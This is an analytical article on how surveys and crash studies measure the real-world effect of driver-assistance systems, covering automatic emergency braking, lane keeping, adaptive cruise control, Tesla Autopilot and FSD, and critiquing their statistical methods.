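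The Drive article is unreliable on this point. It says that 69% ("1380") of respondents who had recently taken a driving test or lesson had learned nothing about these systems. But 1,380 is 69% of all 2,000 respondents, who cannot all have been recent learners.

Differences in wording are a more likely explanation. Someone who once silenced a lane warning in roadworks might say yes to "Do you ever turn any of these off?" but no to "Have you disabled a safety feature?", which suggests a lasting decision. A long list of features also gives people more chances to say yes, and the British list included speed assist, the feature drivers switched off most. None of the three accounts gives the full question. Until the organizations publish their questions, the figures are not good evidence of a difference between Britain and Australia, or of a trend.

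Of the drivers in the Monash sample who had switched features off, 41% said they did not trust them and 30% found them irritating. Only about 100 drivers were in this group, so the margin of error is around 10 points. Haghani and colleagues also say that nearly 45% of drivers have turned off lane keeping, but this cannot describe the Monash sample, in which only 20% had turned off any feature.

### What switching off does to a feature's benefit

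A feature prevents nothing while it is off. If it reduces crashes by a known amount when it is on, its overall effect is

overall reduction = reduction when on × share of relevant driving with it on

The relevant driving is the driving in which the feature could help. For lane keeping, that excludes roads without markings and speeds below the system's minimum. Suppose that a feature prevents half of the crashes it targets and is on for 60% of the relevant driving:

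0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30

The feature reduces crashes by 30% overall. Of every 100 crashes that would happen without it, 60 would occur at times when drivers have it switched on, and it prevents 30 of those. The other 40 still happen because the feature is off.

This calculation assumes that the 60% of miles driven with the system on would have produced 60% of the crashes without it. That is true only if users and non-users face equal risk, and they may not. People who drive fast and close to the car in front get more warnings, which gives them more reason to switch the system off. If non-users have twice the underlying crash rate, users would have had only 43% of the crashes without the system, and the overall reduction is 21%. If users have twice the underlying rate instead, the overall reduction is 38%.

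Crash studies estimate that AEB halves front-to-rear crashes in equipped cars. That estimate already includes any loss from drivers switching AEB off, so multiplying it by the 66% of British users who don't switch it off, to get a benefit of 33%, would count the loss twice. It would also treat the 34% who do switch it off as never using it, though some switch it off only occasionally. If AEB was on for 90% of the relevant driving in the equipped cars, its effect when on was about 56%.

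The formula is more useful for choosing between designs. In an invented example, a sensitive lane-keeping system prevents 50% of its target crashes when on, and a gentler one prevents 40%. If drivers keep the first on for 60% of their driving and the second for 90%, the first prevents 30% of those crashes overall and the second 36%. The less capable system prevents more crashes because drivers tolerate it better. Real systems involve the same trade-off, and here perceived safety directly affects measured safety, because a driver who switches lane keeping off in the mistaken belief that it is dangerous loses its protection.

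Organizations that rate new cars have begun to take account of systems that annoy drivers into switching them off. According to Which?, Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating program, planned to add real-world driving to its tests from January 2026 and to consider how easy the systems are to live with. Euro NCAP's counterpart in Australia and New Zealand, ANCAP, now deducts points for lane keeping that intervenes too early or too aggressively, according to the Drive article.

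Default settings limit how much driving is done with a feature switched off. Haghani and colleagues point out that lane keeping usually turns back on when the driver next starts the car. A driver who dislikes it must then turn it off on every trip, and many will forget or not bother. The share of people who ever switch a feature off could therefore be far higher than the share of driving done without it. Checking the settings of parked or passing cars would tell us more about the share of driving done without it than any of these surveys can.

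### What drivers think their cars can do

Trusting a feature too much can be as harmful as switching it off. In the AAA Foundation's 2018 survey, about a quarter of owners overestimated the braking of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which in most versions uses only part of the car's stopping power. Answers like these are among the most useful that a survey can collect, because researchers can check a belief about ACC against the way the system works, which they cannot do with a feeling of safety.

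*Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), a newer study for the AAA Foundation, measured drivers' knowledge of the systems and their confidence in that knowledge. In August and September 2025, the researchers recruited 3,466 American drivers through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Before the survey described any of the systems, respondents marked 16 statements about ACC and 12 about lane centering as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer. One false statement was that ACC "provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent".

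The main comparison was between 1,177 people who had bought their car new and 1,090 who had bought it used:

| | New-car buyers | Used-car buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Put their understanding of ACC in the top category | 44% | 38% |
| Put their understanding of lane centering in the top category | 38% | 31% |
| Average test score, ACC | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Average test score, lane centering | 66.8% | 67.2% |

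People who bought their cars new thought they understood the systems better, but they scored no higher. With groups this large, the study would probably have detected a real advantage of two points on the ACC test. The self-ratings came only from buyers whose cars had the system, while the scores include everyone in each group. This mismatch is too small to matter, because similar shares of the two groups had ACC, and two Canadian researchers cited by Mason and colleagues found that ACC owners scored only about five points higher than non-owners.

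The scores also overstate what people knew, because guessing every answer would give an average of 50%. If people either knew an answer or guessed, a score of 65% means that they knew about 30% of the answers and guessed the other 70%. Some people were probably confidently wrong rather than guessing, which is more dangerous when driving.

The way dealers sell cars may explain the extra confidence. Sellers mentioned ACC to 66% of new-car buyers but only 52% of used-car buyers, and gave a favorable opinion of it to 47% and 36% respectively. They told only 12% of new-car buyers and 6% of used-car buyers when it might not work as expected. A short, enthusiastic demonstration could easily leave people feeling well informed without teaching them anything the test measured. The study did not test this explanation, and people who buy new cars may simply be more confident about technology.

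Mason and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment in which drivers who understood ACC well reacted faster in several situations that it failed to handle. Teaching people about their cars therefore seems useful, although a simulator cannot show how many real crashes the teaching would prevent. Drivers who know a system's limits may also ignore them, especially after years without a problem.

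Marking the answers solves only part of the problem, since researchers still have to rely on what people say about what they drive and how they use it. To qualify for the main 2026 survey, which paid $4.25, respondents had to say in a screening questionnaire that they had recently driven a car with ACC, lane centering or lane keeping. Of the 3,927 people who took it, 254 then said they were not familiar with any of the three, and another 207 failed an attention check. The researchers removed both groups, but other people may have claimed experience they did not have in order to be paid, and kept their answers consistent.

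Respondents can also be honestly mistaken about their cars' systems. Among the buyers, 15% of those with new cars and 18% of those with used ones did not know whether their car had lane centering. Of those who said they had ACC, 31% were unsure whether it worked in stop-and-go traffic. About 17% of ACC owners in each group said they used it almost every time they drove, but some of them may have been thinking of ordinary cruise control.

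Researchers can determine which systems a car has from its vehicle identification number, but they need data recorded by the car to measure how often partial automation was on, and a camera to measure how often the driver looked away. Drivers who admit to texting while using adaptive cruise control are probably telling the truth, but some who deny it may not be.

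## How crash records measure emergency braking, lane-keeping and parking systems

Police record a car's vehicle identification number (VIN) after a crash, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the features installed in each car by VIN. By matching the two records, researchers can identify which crashed cars had automatic emergency braking (AEB) and estimate how many crashes it prevented.

*A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) is the largest study of this kind and a main source for the claim that automatic emergency braking halves front-to-rear crashes.

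### Matching cars to crashes

Nine carmakers supplied the VIN, build date and assistance features of about 98 million vehicles. They use different names for similar features, so MITRE, the nonprofit that runs PARTS, worked with them to sort the features under common definitions.

Sixteen states supplied police reports on 21.2 million crashes involving 36.8 million vehicles. Most states describe the first point of impact as a position on a clock face, where 12 is the front center of the car. MITRE converted descriptions such as "right rear bumper" to the same scale. It then matched VINs in the police reports to those in the carmakers' lists and found 7.7 million vehicles in both. The unmatched vehicles included older cars and cars whose makers had not taken part.

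To isolate the crashes that AEB is meant to prevent, the researchers selected two-vehicle crashes in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of the other, leaving out vehicles that were backing or parked. They counted a car as striking if its first contact was at 11, 12 or 1 o'clock, and as struck if it was at 5, 6 or 7 o'clock. This gave about 583,000 striking cars and 983,000 struck ones. The AEB estimate comes from these 1.6 million vehicles, but the press release, MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), gives only the starting totals of 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes.

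Every front-to-rear crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, but the two totals differ because the other vehicle was often not on the carmakers' lists. Many of the cars that ran into these fairly new vehicles were older ones without AEB.

Neither record shows whether AEB was switched on, so the results describe cars equipped with it, whether or not it was on. Police reports also miss many minor crashes. If AEB slows a car so much that it only taps the bumper ahead and nobody calls the police, the crash won't appear in the data.

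### Using one type of crash to estimate driving

Police reports do not record how far each car had been driven, so quasi-induced exposure uses a second type of crash, the control crash, as a proxy for the amount of driving. PARTS uses crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. A car that is driven more should be hit this way more often, and its own AEB should make little difference to whether the driver behind stops in time.

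The formula is

reduction = 1 − (equipped striking ÷ equipped struck) ÷ (unequipped striking ÷ unequipped struck)

Here is an invented example:

| | Striking cars | Struck cars |
|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 300 | 1,000 |
| Without AEB | 900 | 1,500 |

The cars with AEB have 0.3 striking crashes for every struck one, and the cars without it have 0.6. Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives 0.5, a 50% reduction. Comparing only the striking cars, 300 and 900, would give a 67% reduction, which is too high because the cars with AEB were struck two-thirds as often, which suggests that they were driven two-thirds as far.

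The answer changes if AEB affects how often other drivers run into the back of the car. This could happen because a car that brakes hard, especially for no reason, gives the driver behind less time to react. To correct for it, multiply the formula's ratio by the relative rate of struck crashes:

true rate ratio = ratio from the formula × (struck rate with AEB ÷ struck rate without AEB)

If AEB makes crashes in which the equipped car is struck 10% more common, the true ratio in the example is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, and the reduction is 45% instead of 50%. If AEB makes them 10% less common, perhaps because an early warning lets the driver brake more gently, the ratio is 0.45 and the reduction is 55%.

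Differences between drivers cause a similar error. A careful driver hits other cars less often but still gets hit from behind, so the formula's estimate of AEB's benefit would include the effect of the driver's caution. If the people who bought AEB would have had 10% fewer striking crashes anyway, the real effect in the example is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%.

### The 49% estimate

PARTS found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. Applying the plain formula to the study's counts gives 58%. The 49% figure comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds that a car was the one that struck the other. The model adjusts for driver age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, road type, vehicle type, model year and several other factors.

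Newer cars tend to crash less in general, and by model year 2020 few of them lacked AEB, so the researchers could not easily separate the effect of AEB from that of being a newer car. To correct for this, they assumed that the trend across model years 2015 to 2019 had continued, and subtracted it. The estimated reduction was then 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. The improvement is statistically significant, but the 52% could be wrong if the earlier trend did not continue.

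The narrow confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between drivers that the model did not adjust for, such as how closely they follow other cars. Those differences are unlikely to explain most of the 49% reduction. To produce the whole effect, people with AEB would have to be half as likely, even without it, to hit the car ahead as other people of the same age and sex in similar vehicles. The estimate also did not shrink as AEB went from an option that buyers chose to a feature of nearly every new car.

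Results from government track tests are another reason to think the braking itself prevents crashes. Models that had failed NHTSA's test of automatic braking behind a slower car had a smaller reduction in crashes than AEB-equipped cars overall, which differences between buyers would not easily explain. The reduction was also smaller for heavier vehicles, by about 4% for every extra 1,000 pounds, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck.

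### Checking the method against real mileage

*Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (PARTS, June 2025) tested whether struck crashes are a good substitute for miles driven. The nine carmakers each chose one small SUV and one pickup from model years 2018 to 2023, and together they supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles. The readings came from dealer visits and the cars' own data connections, and the researchers used them to estimate each car's mileage at the end of every year.

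| | With AEB | Without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven (millions) | 66,761 | 23,680 |
| Striking crashes | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Striking crashes per million miles | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Struck crashes | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| Struck crashes per million miles | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Automatic emergency braking reduced striking crashes by 50% (47% to 53%) when the researchers measured exposure in miles, and by 48% (44% to 51%) when they used quasi-induced exposure. Both estimates adjust for model year, state, calendar year and whether the car belonged to a fleet.

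This is good evidence that struck crashes work as a measure of driving. But both calculations used the same 11,317 striking crashes, so differences between drivers could have affected both estimates. If cautious people were more likely to buy cars with AEB, both estimates would be too high. The mileage data also did not show who was driving, on what roads or in what weather.

The rates in the table are lower than the 0.5 striking crashes per million miles assumed earlier for a driver without AEB, partly because PARTS counts only crashes between two vehicles. At 0.22 crashes per million miles, AEB would prevent one such crash about every 760 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, instead of every 333 years.

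The mileage data also let the researchers check quasi-induced exposure's assumption that AEB does not affect how often a car is struck. Cars with AEB were struck 6% less often per mile than cars without it, with an interval of 1% to 10%. If AEB caused that difference, the usual formula slightly understates its benefit, and the corrected estimate is 1 − 0.52 × 0.94, or about 51%, rather than 48%.

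Analyzing each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from 3% more struck crashes to 14% fewer, so there may be no effect. Either result is evidence against frequent unwarranted braking by AEB in front of other traffic, which should have made struck crashes noticeably more common. However, an average over 18 models could still hide a fault in one of them.

### Injuries

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses the same data to estimate how AEB affects crashes of different severity:

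| Worst injury in the crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The researchers compared the striking cars at each level of crash severity with the same full set of struck cars. The struck cars represent the amount of driving, which does not depend on how badly anyone was hurt, so limiting them to equally severe crashes would have been a mistake.

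AEB can reduce injury crashes by preventing the crash or by slowing the car enough that nobody gets hurt. The study cannot separate these two effects, but the slowing probably explains why the reduction is larger for injury crashes than for all crashes.

The 55% reduction is for crashes rated "moderate or worse," which include every crash in which police suspected at least a minor injury. Nearly 90% of these crashes involved nothing worse, so the result is less impressive than the label suggests. The reduction was 57% for minor-injury crashes alone and lower for serious and fatal crashes, possibly because of high speeds and impaired drivers, which AEB was not designed to handle. There were too few fatal crashes to study separately. Police officers at the scene, not doctors, rated the severity of injuries.

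The estimated reduction in moderate-or-worse crashes was 49.1% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 58.5% for 2021 to 2023, which NHTSA describes as approaching 60% in newer models. The increase was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Curves, winter roads and older drivers

In August 2026, PARTS reported that cars with AEB were "overrepresented" in front-to-rear crashes on curves, on wintry surfaces and among older drivers. This means that, among cars that hit the vehicle ahead, the share with AEB was higher in those conditions than overall, not that AEB makes crashes more likely there. About 21% of all the striking cars had AEB. On curves the share was 25.4%, still well below the 37.3% of struck cars on curves that had it.

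Treating these percentages as counts, the plain formula gives a ratio for curves of

(25.4 ÷ 37.3) ÷ (74.6 ÷ 62.7) ≈ 0.57

or a reduction of 43%. The same calculation for other conditions gives:

| Condition | Striking cars with AEB | Struck cars with AEB | Unadjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 20.5% | 37.9% | 58% |
| Curve | 25.4% | 37.3% | 43% |
| Dry surface | 20.6% | 38.2% | 58% |
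| Snow or slush | 27.7% | 33.8% | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 30.5% | 36.0% | 22% |
| Driver aged 14–24 | 17.8% | 34.3% | 59% |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 31.5% | 44.5% | 43% |

The reductions are rough and probably too high because they omit the adjustments that lowered the overall figure from 58% to 49%. But in every row, cars with AEB had fewer striking crashes than the formula would predict if AEB had no effect.

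The shares in the second column depend on how many cars had AEB as well as on how well it works, so they are not estimates of its effectiveness. Suppose that AEB halves striking crashes in two towns where people drive the same amount, but 20% of cars have it in the first town and 60% in the second. Cars with AEB would then make up 11% of the striking cars in the first town and 43% in the second.

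This explains only part of the result for older drivers, who are more likely than young ones to have AEB. In the main 2025 study, which did estimate effectiveness, AEB reduced crashes by 52.3% for drivers under 25 but by only 35.3% for those aged 75 and over. PARTS suggests that older drivers may more often meet situations that AEB handles badly, such as another car cutting in front of them, but calls this speculative.

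The partnership warns that regional differences in how many cars have AEB could explain the result for winter roads. That seems unlikely, because AEB was less common than average among cars struck on snow or ice. A simpler explanation is that tires grip poorly on ice, however early the car brakes, and that snow can cover a sensor. Only 1.3% of the striking crashes happened on snow, slush, ice or frost, so even a large loss of effectiveness there would barely change the national average.

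### Pedestrians and cyclists

AEB that can detect pedestrians had a much smaller effect. PARTS estimated a 9% reduction (interval 3% to 14%) in crashes where the front of a car hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone using a scooter or wheelchair. The study counted only crashes with a possible injury or worse, because police reports miss many of the others. The later injury study found a 10% reduction in fatal or serious crashes, but the interval ran from 1.5% to 17.8%.

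These estimates depend more on the statistical adjustments than the one for front-to-rear crashes does. This table compares the plain formula, applied to the counts in the main study, with the published results:

| System | Crashes it should prevent | Plain formula | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Front-to-rear | 58% | 49% |
| Pedestrian AEB | With pedestrians, cyclists and similar | 26% | 9% |
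| Lane departure warning only | One car leaving the road | 8% | 2% |
| Warning and lane keeping | One car leaving the road | 32% | 5% |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | One car leaving the road | 40% | 4% |

After adjustment, most of the difference between the two groups of cars remains for AEB but disappears for the other systems, so differences in drivers, roads and vehicle age explained much more of it than those systems did. An unmeasured factor could explain the remaining difference or hide a larger benefit. The 9% estimate is encouraging, but much less certain than the 49% estimate.

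### Lane keeping

Lane departure warning alone had no statistically significant effect in PARTS's main study. Adding lane keeping gave a 5% reduction (3% to 8%) in crashes where a single car left the road. Adding lane centering gave a 4% reduction (1% to 8%), although some cars with lane centering also had partial automation.

Struck crashes are a poorer stand-in for driving here because cars are usually hit from behind in traffic, while many cars that run off the road do so where there is little traffic. In the data for August 2026, 63% of the road-departure crashes were on two-lane roads, compared with 31% of the struck crashes. The mileage check was also inconclusive, with an estimate of 13% fewer crashes for lane systems that steer and an interval from 40% fewer to 25% more.

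The effect is probably small partly because drivers switch lane keeping off. The system also does not work below a minimum speed, and drivers can override it. Police reports do not record whether the road had clear lane markings. None of this easily explains why cars with lane centering benefited least on roads with speed limits above 65 mph, where the system should work best.

In *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, NHTSA researcher Scharber (2024) found a larger effect in fatal crashes. The study combined federal records of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 with equipment information from an industry yearbook. Models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be in a fatal crash in which a single vehicle left the road. The interval was 2% to 42%, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

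Part of the gap between 5% and 24% may come from which crashes the studies counted. Scharber left out cars that had skidded or swerved to avoid something, because lane keeping could not be expected to help them. PARTS used a broader definition that also covered rollovers and collisions with fixed objects. If drivers drifting off the road account for half of all road-departure crashes, and lane keeping prevents 24% of those but none of the others, it reduces road-departure crashes by 12% overall.

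Lane keeping may also matter more in severe crashes. In the injury study, PARTS estimated that the combination with lane centering reduced fatal or serious road departures by 12%, with an interval of 1% to 21%. This is compatible with the 24% estimate because both are uncertain. Scharber cautions that other features that often accompany lane keeping, such as AEB or blind spot warning, may explain part of the effect.

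Earlier studies that Scharber reviewed estimated an 8% to 15% reduction in road departures of any severity. One of them, a study of Toyotas by Spicer and colleagues, found a 9% reduction when it measured exposure by days since purchase instead of struck crashes, so the benefit is less likely to be just a product of quasi-induced exposure. Lane keeping therefore probably prevents some road departures, perhaps one in ten or twenty, and its effect on deaths could be larger.

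### Parking and reversing

The PARTS studies cannot measure the effects of parking systems because their crash definitions exclude vehicles that were backing or parked. The best-known estimate comes from an older study by Cicchino, who found that rear cameras, parking sensors and automatic rear braking together reduced police-reported backing crashes by 78%.

None of those three features steers the car, so the 78% figure does not measure the safety of self-parking. It is still relevant to the 2020 survey, because most of the parking-assist owners surveyed probably had only sensors that beep. Sensors are part of a combination that seems to prevent many crashes, although the automatic braking may account for most of the reduction. If most of these owners did have only sensors, many of the uneasy ones were complaining about a feature that was unlikely to make them less safe.

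Police reports are a weak source of data on minor parking-lot crashes because they omit most of them. Insurance claims would capture more.

### Who controls the studies

Carmakers have a commercial interest in these results. According to NHTSA, they also help identify and scope PARTS research projects, each participant has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. A single carmaker could therefore block a study that might embarrass it. In its press release, MITRE quotes the partnership's communications chair, who was also head of vehicle safety for Mazda in North America, praising the industry for developing these systems voluntarily.

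As safeguards, the US Department of Transportation pays for the whole program, and MITRE, which does not make cars, holds and analyzes the data. PARTS has also published unflattering results, including the small effects of lane keeping and the weaker performance of AEB in large pickups. The bigger concern is that outsiders cannot see results for individual carmakers. To protect the companies' identities, PARTS publishes results only for groups of vehicles that include models from at least three carmakers. Each company can compare its own cars with the average, but a buyer cannot tell from the 49% figure whether a particular carmaker's AEB prevents 60% of these crashes or 30%.

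## Why systems that steer and set speed continuously are harder to judge

Most drivers leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) on all the time, so comparing cars with and without it comes close to measuring its effect in use. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) and partial automation work only when the driver switches them on, which is mostly on freeways, where there are already few crashes per mile. Crash records also seldom show whether the system was on. Any effect on an equipped car's total crashes is therefore small and easy to confuse with differences between drivers.

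### How much drivers use them

Cicchino cites recorded use from a field trial of Volvo's partial automation. Drivers had the system on for an average of 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version, and individual drivers' use ranged from 0.2% to 65%.

In data from cars with General Motors' Super Cruise, which works only on certain mapped freeways, use varies just as much. Nobody ever used the system in 28% of the cars. Drivers who did use it had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on those roads, but nearly half had it on for less than 10%. If the cars covered similar distances, the average for all equipped cars was about 29%, and roughly six out of ten had the system on for less than 10% of those miles.

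How much drivers use these systems limits the crash reduction that a study of equipped cars could find. Suppose that partial automation is on for 20% of freeway miles and that those miles are as risky as the rest. Even if it prevented every crash while on, equipped cars would have only 20% fewer freeway crashes. The true limit may be lower, because drivers use these systems less on curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

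### The Nissan and BMW study

Cicchino looked for an effect where it should be easiest to find. The study took police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and estimated mileage from odometer readings. For the 2017–2019 Nissan Rogue, it counted crashes in which the Rogue hit the vehicle ahead, first on freeways and then on other roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less:

| Equipment | Freeway crashes | Rate per 100 million miles | Slow-road crashes | Rate per 100 million miles |
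|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AEB | 525 | 15.9 | 597 | 18.1 |
| AEB alone | 422 | 11.7 | 432 | 12.0 |
| AEB and ACC | 107 | 10.7 | 121 | 12.1 |
| AEB and partial automation | 73 | 8.9 | 54 | 6.6 |

Rogues with partial automation had a freeway rate ratio of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00) compared with those that had AEB alone, after adjustment for state, model year and the driver's age and sex. That looks like a 26% reduction beyond the benefit of AEB.

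On slow roads, however, the reduction was even larger, with a ratio of 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80). Drivers seldom use ACC on local streets, and below 37 mph the Rogue's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. If partial automation had prevented the crashes, the gap should have been large on freeways and close to zero on slow roads. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain most of the slow-road gap, and it probably affects freeway crashes too.

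If that other factor reduced crashes equally on both types of road, dividing one ratio by the other would isolate the effect of partial automation:

0.74 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.30

This result corresponds to 30% more freeway crashes, but it is too uncertain to be evidence of harm. A rough interval, based on the two published intervals, runs from 17% fewer crashes to twice as many.

Recorded use is another reason to doubt the 26% figure. If Rogue owners used their system as much as the Volvo drivers did on average, it could not have prevented 26% of their freeway crashes even if it worked perfectly. If their use matched the Super Cruise average of 29%, then while on, it would have had to prevent about nine in ten of the crashes that AEB did not.

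By the same reasoning, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It counted only 73 freeway crashes in about 820 million miles of driving, so a reduction would have had to be about 26% or more to be statistically significant. A system that was on for 20% of freeway miles and halved crashes during those miles would have reduced freeway crashes overall by only 10%.

The mileage data could also have hidden a benefit because they did not separate freeway miles from other miles. People who drive long distances on freeways have more reason to pay for partial automation. Suppose Rogue owners with AEB alone drove 30% of their miles on freeways and 30% on slow roads. If owners with partial automation drove 43% on freeways and 17% on slow roads, the slow-road gap would disappear and the ratio per freeway mile would be about 0.52, not 0.74. Such a large difference between buyers of the same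 model seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the result.

### Headlights, buyers and older designs

Headlights may explain part of the difference in crashes where the car left its lane. On freeways, Rogues with partial automation had 25% fewer such crashes than Rogues with lane keeping alone. The reduction was 43% in the dark and much smaller in daylight. According to IIHS (2024), Nissan's marketing materials indicate that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights. In other research, IIHS found that such headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%.

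That is too little to explain the whole 43%, and headlights should matter less in rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has taillights. The people who chose the option may have driven more carefully. Crash rates can differ greatly between groups of drivers. Compared with Rogue drivers aged 25 to 64, those under 25 had about 2.5 times the freeway rear-end crash rate, and those aged 65 and over had half the rate. The study adjusted for age, but that doesn't remove differences in caution between drivers of the same age.

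The BMW results were less favorable to partial automation. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than those with lane keeping alone, but the interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino did not analyze BMW rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had better AEB.

All these systems were early designs, on cars from model years 2013 to 2019. Newer ones may prevent more crashes, or they may let drivers be less attentive. The president of IIHS called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Buyers have little reason to expect fewer crashes from these Nissan or BMW systems, but the study was too small to show that the systems had no effect.

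### Insurance claims

Insurance records include many minor crashes that police never see. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute used them to study the same Nissan and BMW models. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB. Rogues that also had ACC or partial automation showed no further reduction.

For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with AEB and 25% with AEB and ACC. The extra 12 percentage points may come from the better AEB on cars with ACC rather than from ACC itself. Adding partial automation made no significant further difference.

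These studies were unlikely to find a freeway benefit. As IIHS explains, the claims do not show the type of road or whether the system was on, and they include many low-speed bumps.

Even in police data, few crashes are the kind that partial automation might prevent. Cicchino reports that in 2021 only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstates. If every car had partial automation and drivers used it for 29% of interstate miles, crashes of these types with the system on would make up about 1.7% of all crashes. Preventing half of those would reduce total crashes by less than 1%, and AEB and lane keeping would already have prevented some of them.

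### Counting the significant results

Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), of the consulting firm Exponent, reach a more favorable conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*. They reviewed the crash studies and found that every statistically significant result pointed to fewer crashes with partial automation. For example, three of the four insurance studies they reviewed found a significant reduction in at least one type of claim.

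This is a reasonable argument against the view that partial automation has clearly made driving more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of a benefit, because the result depends on the comparison group. Lennox and colleagues count the BMW insurance study as favorable, apparently because cars with the full package had fewer claims than cars without it. Cicchino reads the same study as showing no added benefit, because cars with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control did just as well. In Cicchino's own study, the clearest reduction in rear-end crashes from adding partial automation was on slow roads, where drivers would hardly have used it.

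Lennox and colleagues also describe studies that compare the same cars with the system on and off. This avoids the dilution from drivers who rarely use the system, but it requires data that usually only the manufacturer has. A 2022 study of Super Cruise took this approach but had only 8 relevant crashes. If the system was on for 40% of the miles, we would expect it to have been on in about 3 of the 8 crashes if it had no effect, and in 2 if it halved the crash rate. Eight crashes are too few to tell which is true.

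### Goodall's adjustment

Tesla has far more data. In 2018 it began publishing the average distance between crashes, both with its Autopilot system on and with drivers steering for themselves while features such as AEB were active. From mid-2018 to early 2021, the crash rate was on average 43% lower with Autopilot.

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated how much of that difference was due to road type. In an earlier study of Tesla drivers, 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of the other miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways. In a large American study of ordinary driving, crashes were 2.01 times as common per mile off freeways as on them.

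If the freeway crash rate is 1 and Autopilot has no effect, the average rates would be

with Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 ≈ 1.07

without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 ≈ 1.71

The first is 37% lower than the second, so a system with no effect on crashes would have seemed to prevent more than a third of them. After the adjustment, Autopilot's average advantage fell from 43% to 10%. The adjusted advantage was about 2% in the quarters up to the end of 2019 and 19% from 2020 on. Lennox and colleagues applied the same method to a longer series and found a statistically significant advantage of about a fifth at the start, and it grew after that.

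All these results depend heavily on the estimate that driving off freeways is 2.01 times as risky as driving on them. If the ratio is above about 2.3, the entire 43% difference disappears. Goodall based the estimate on severe and police-reportable crashes, the category that seemed closest to Tesla's definition. That category is broader than Tesla's, which covers crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. In Tesla's 2025 data, the ratio for those crashes is about 3.5. With that ratio, Goodall's method would show about a third more crashes with Autopilot than with manual driving. This does not show that Autopilot was harmful, because Tesla defines freeways differently and the data come from later years. But the adjustment is too uncertain to establish a 10% benefit.

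### Tesla's newer figures

Better data by road type have since become available. Tesla's *Article 39*, evidence the company prepared for European approval, covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is partial automation that requires constant supervision, though it also works on city streets. These are the rates of major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, in North America from January to October 2025:

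| Road type | Manual driving with active safety features, per million miles | FSD, per million miles | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% |
| Arterial | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% |
| Local access | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% |
| All roads, as driven | 0.507 | 0.200 | 61% |
| All roads, same mix for both | 0.507 | 0.262 | 48% |

The last two rows follow from Tesla's counts. Highway miles made up a larger share of FSD driving than of manual driving, which explains 13 percentage points of the overall difference. If FSD had been used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, the reduction would still be 48%, much more than Goodall found for Autopilot. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since the FSD rate is based on 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles.

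Differences in when FSD is used, and by whom, could still affect the comparison with manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that the figures do not account for traffic, weather or time of day, and calls them observational associations, not causal estimates. Drivers may take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, so the hardest miles would be counted as manual driving. The FSD group includes only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4, while the manual group appears to include older cars.

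The whole gap could exist without any effect from FSD only if manual miles were, for other reasons, about twice as risky as FSD miles on the same type of road. That would be a large difference, but it is possible given how much crash rates vary between drivers. Tesla could run a check like Cicchino's by comparing how often FSD users and other owners crash when driving manually. If FSD users crashed less often, FSD could not account for the whole gap.

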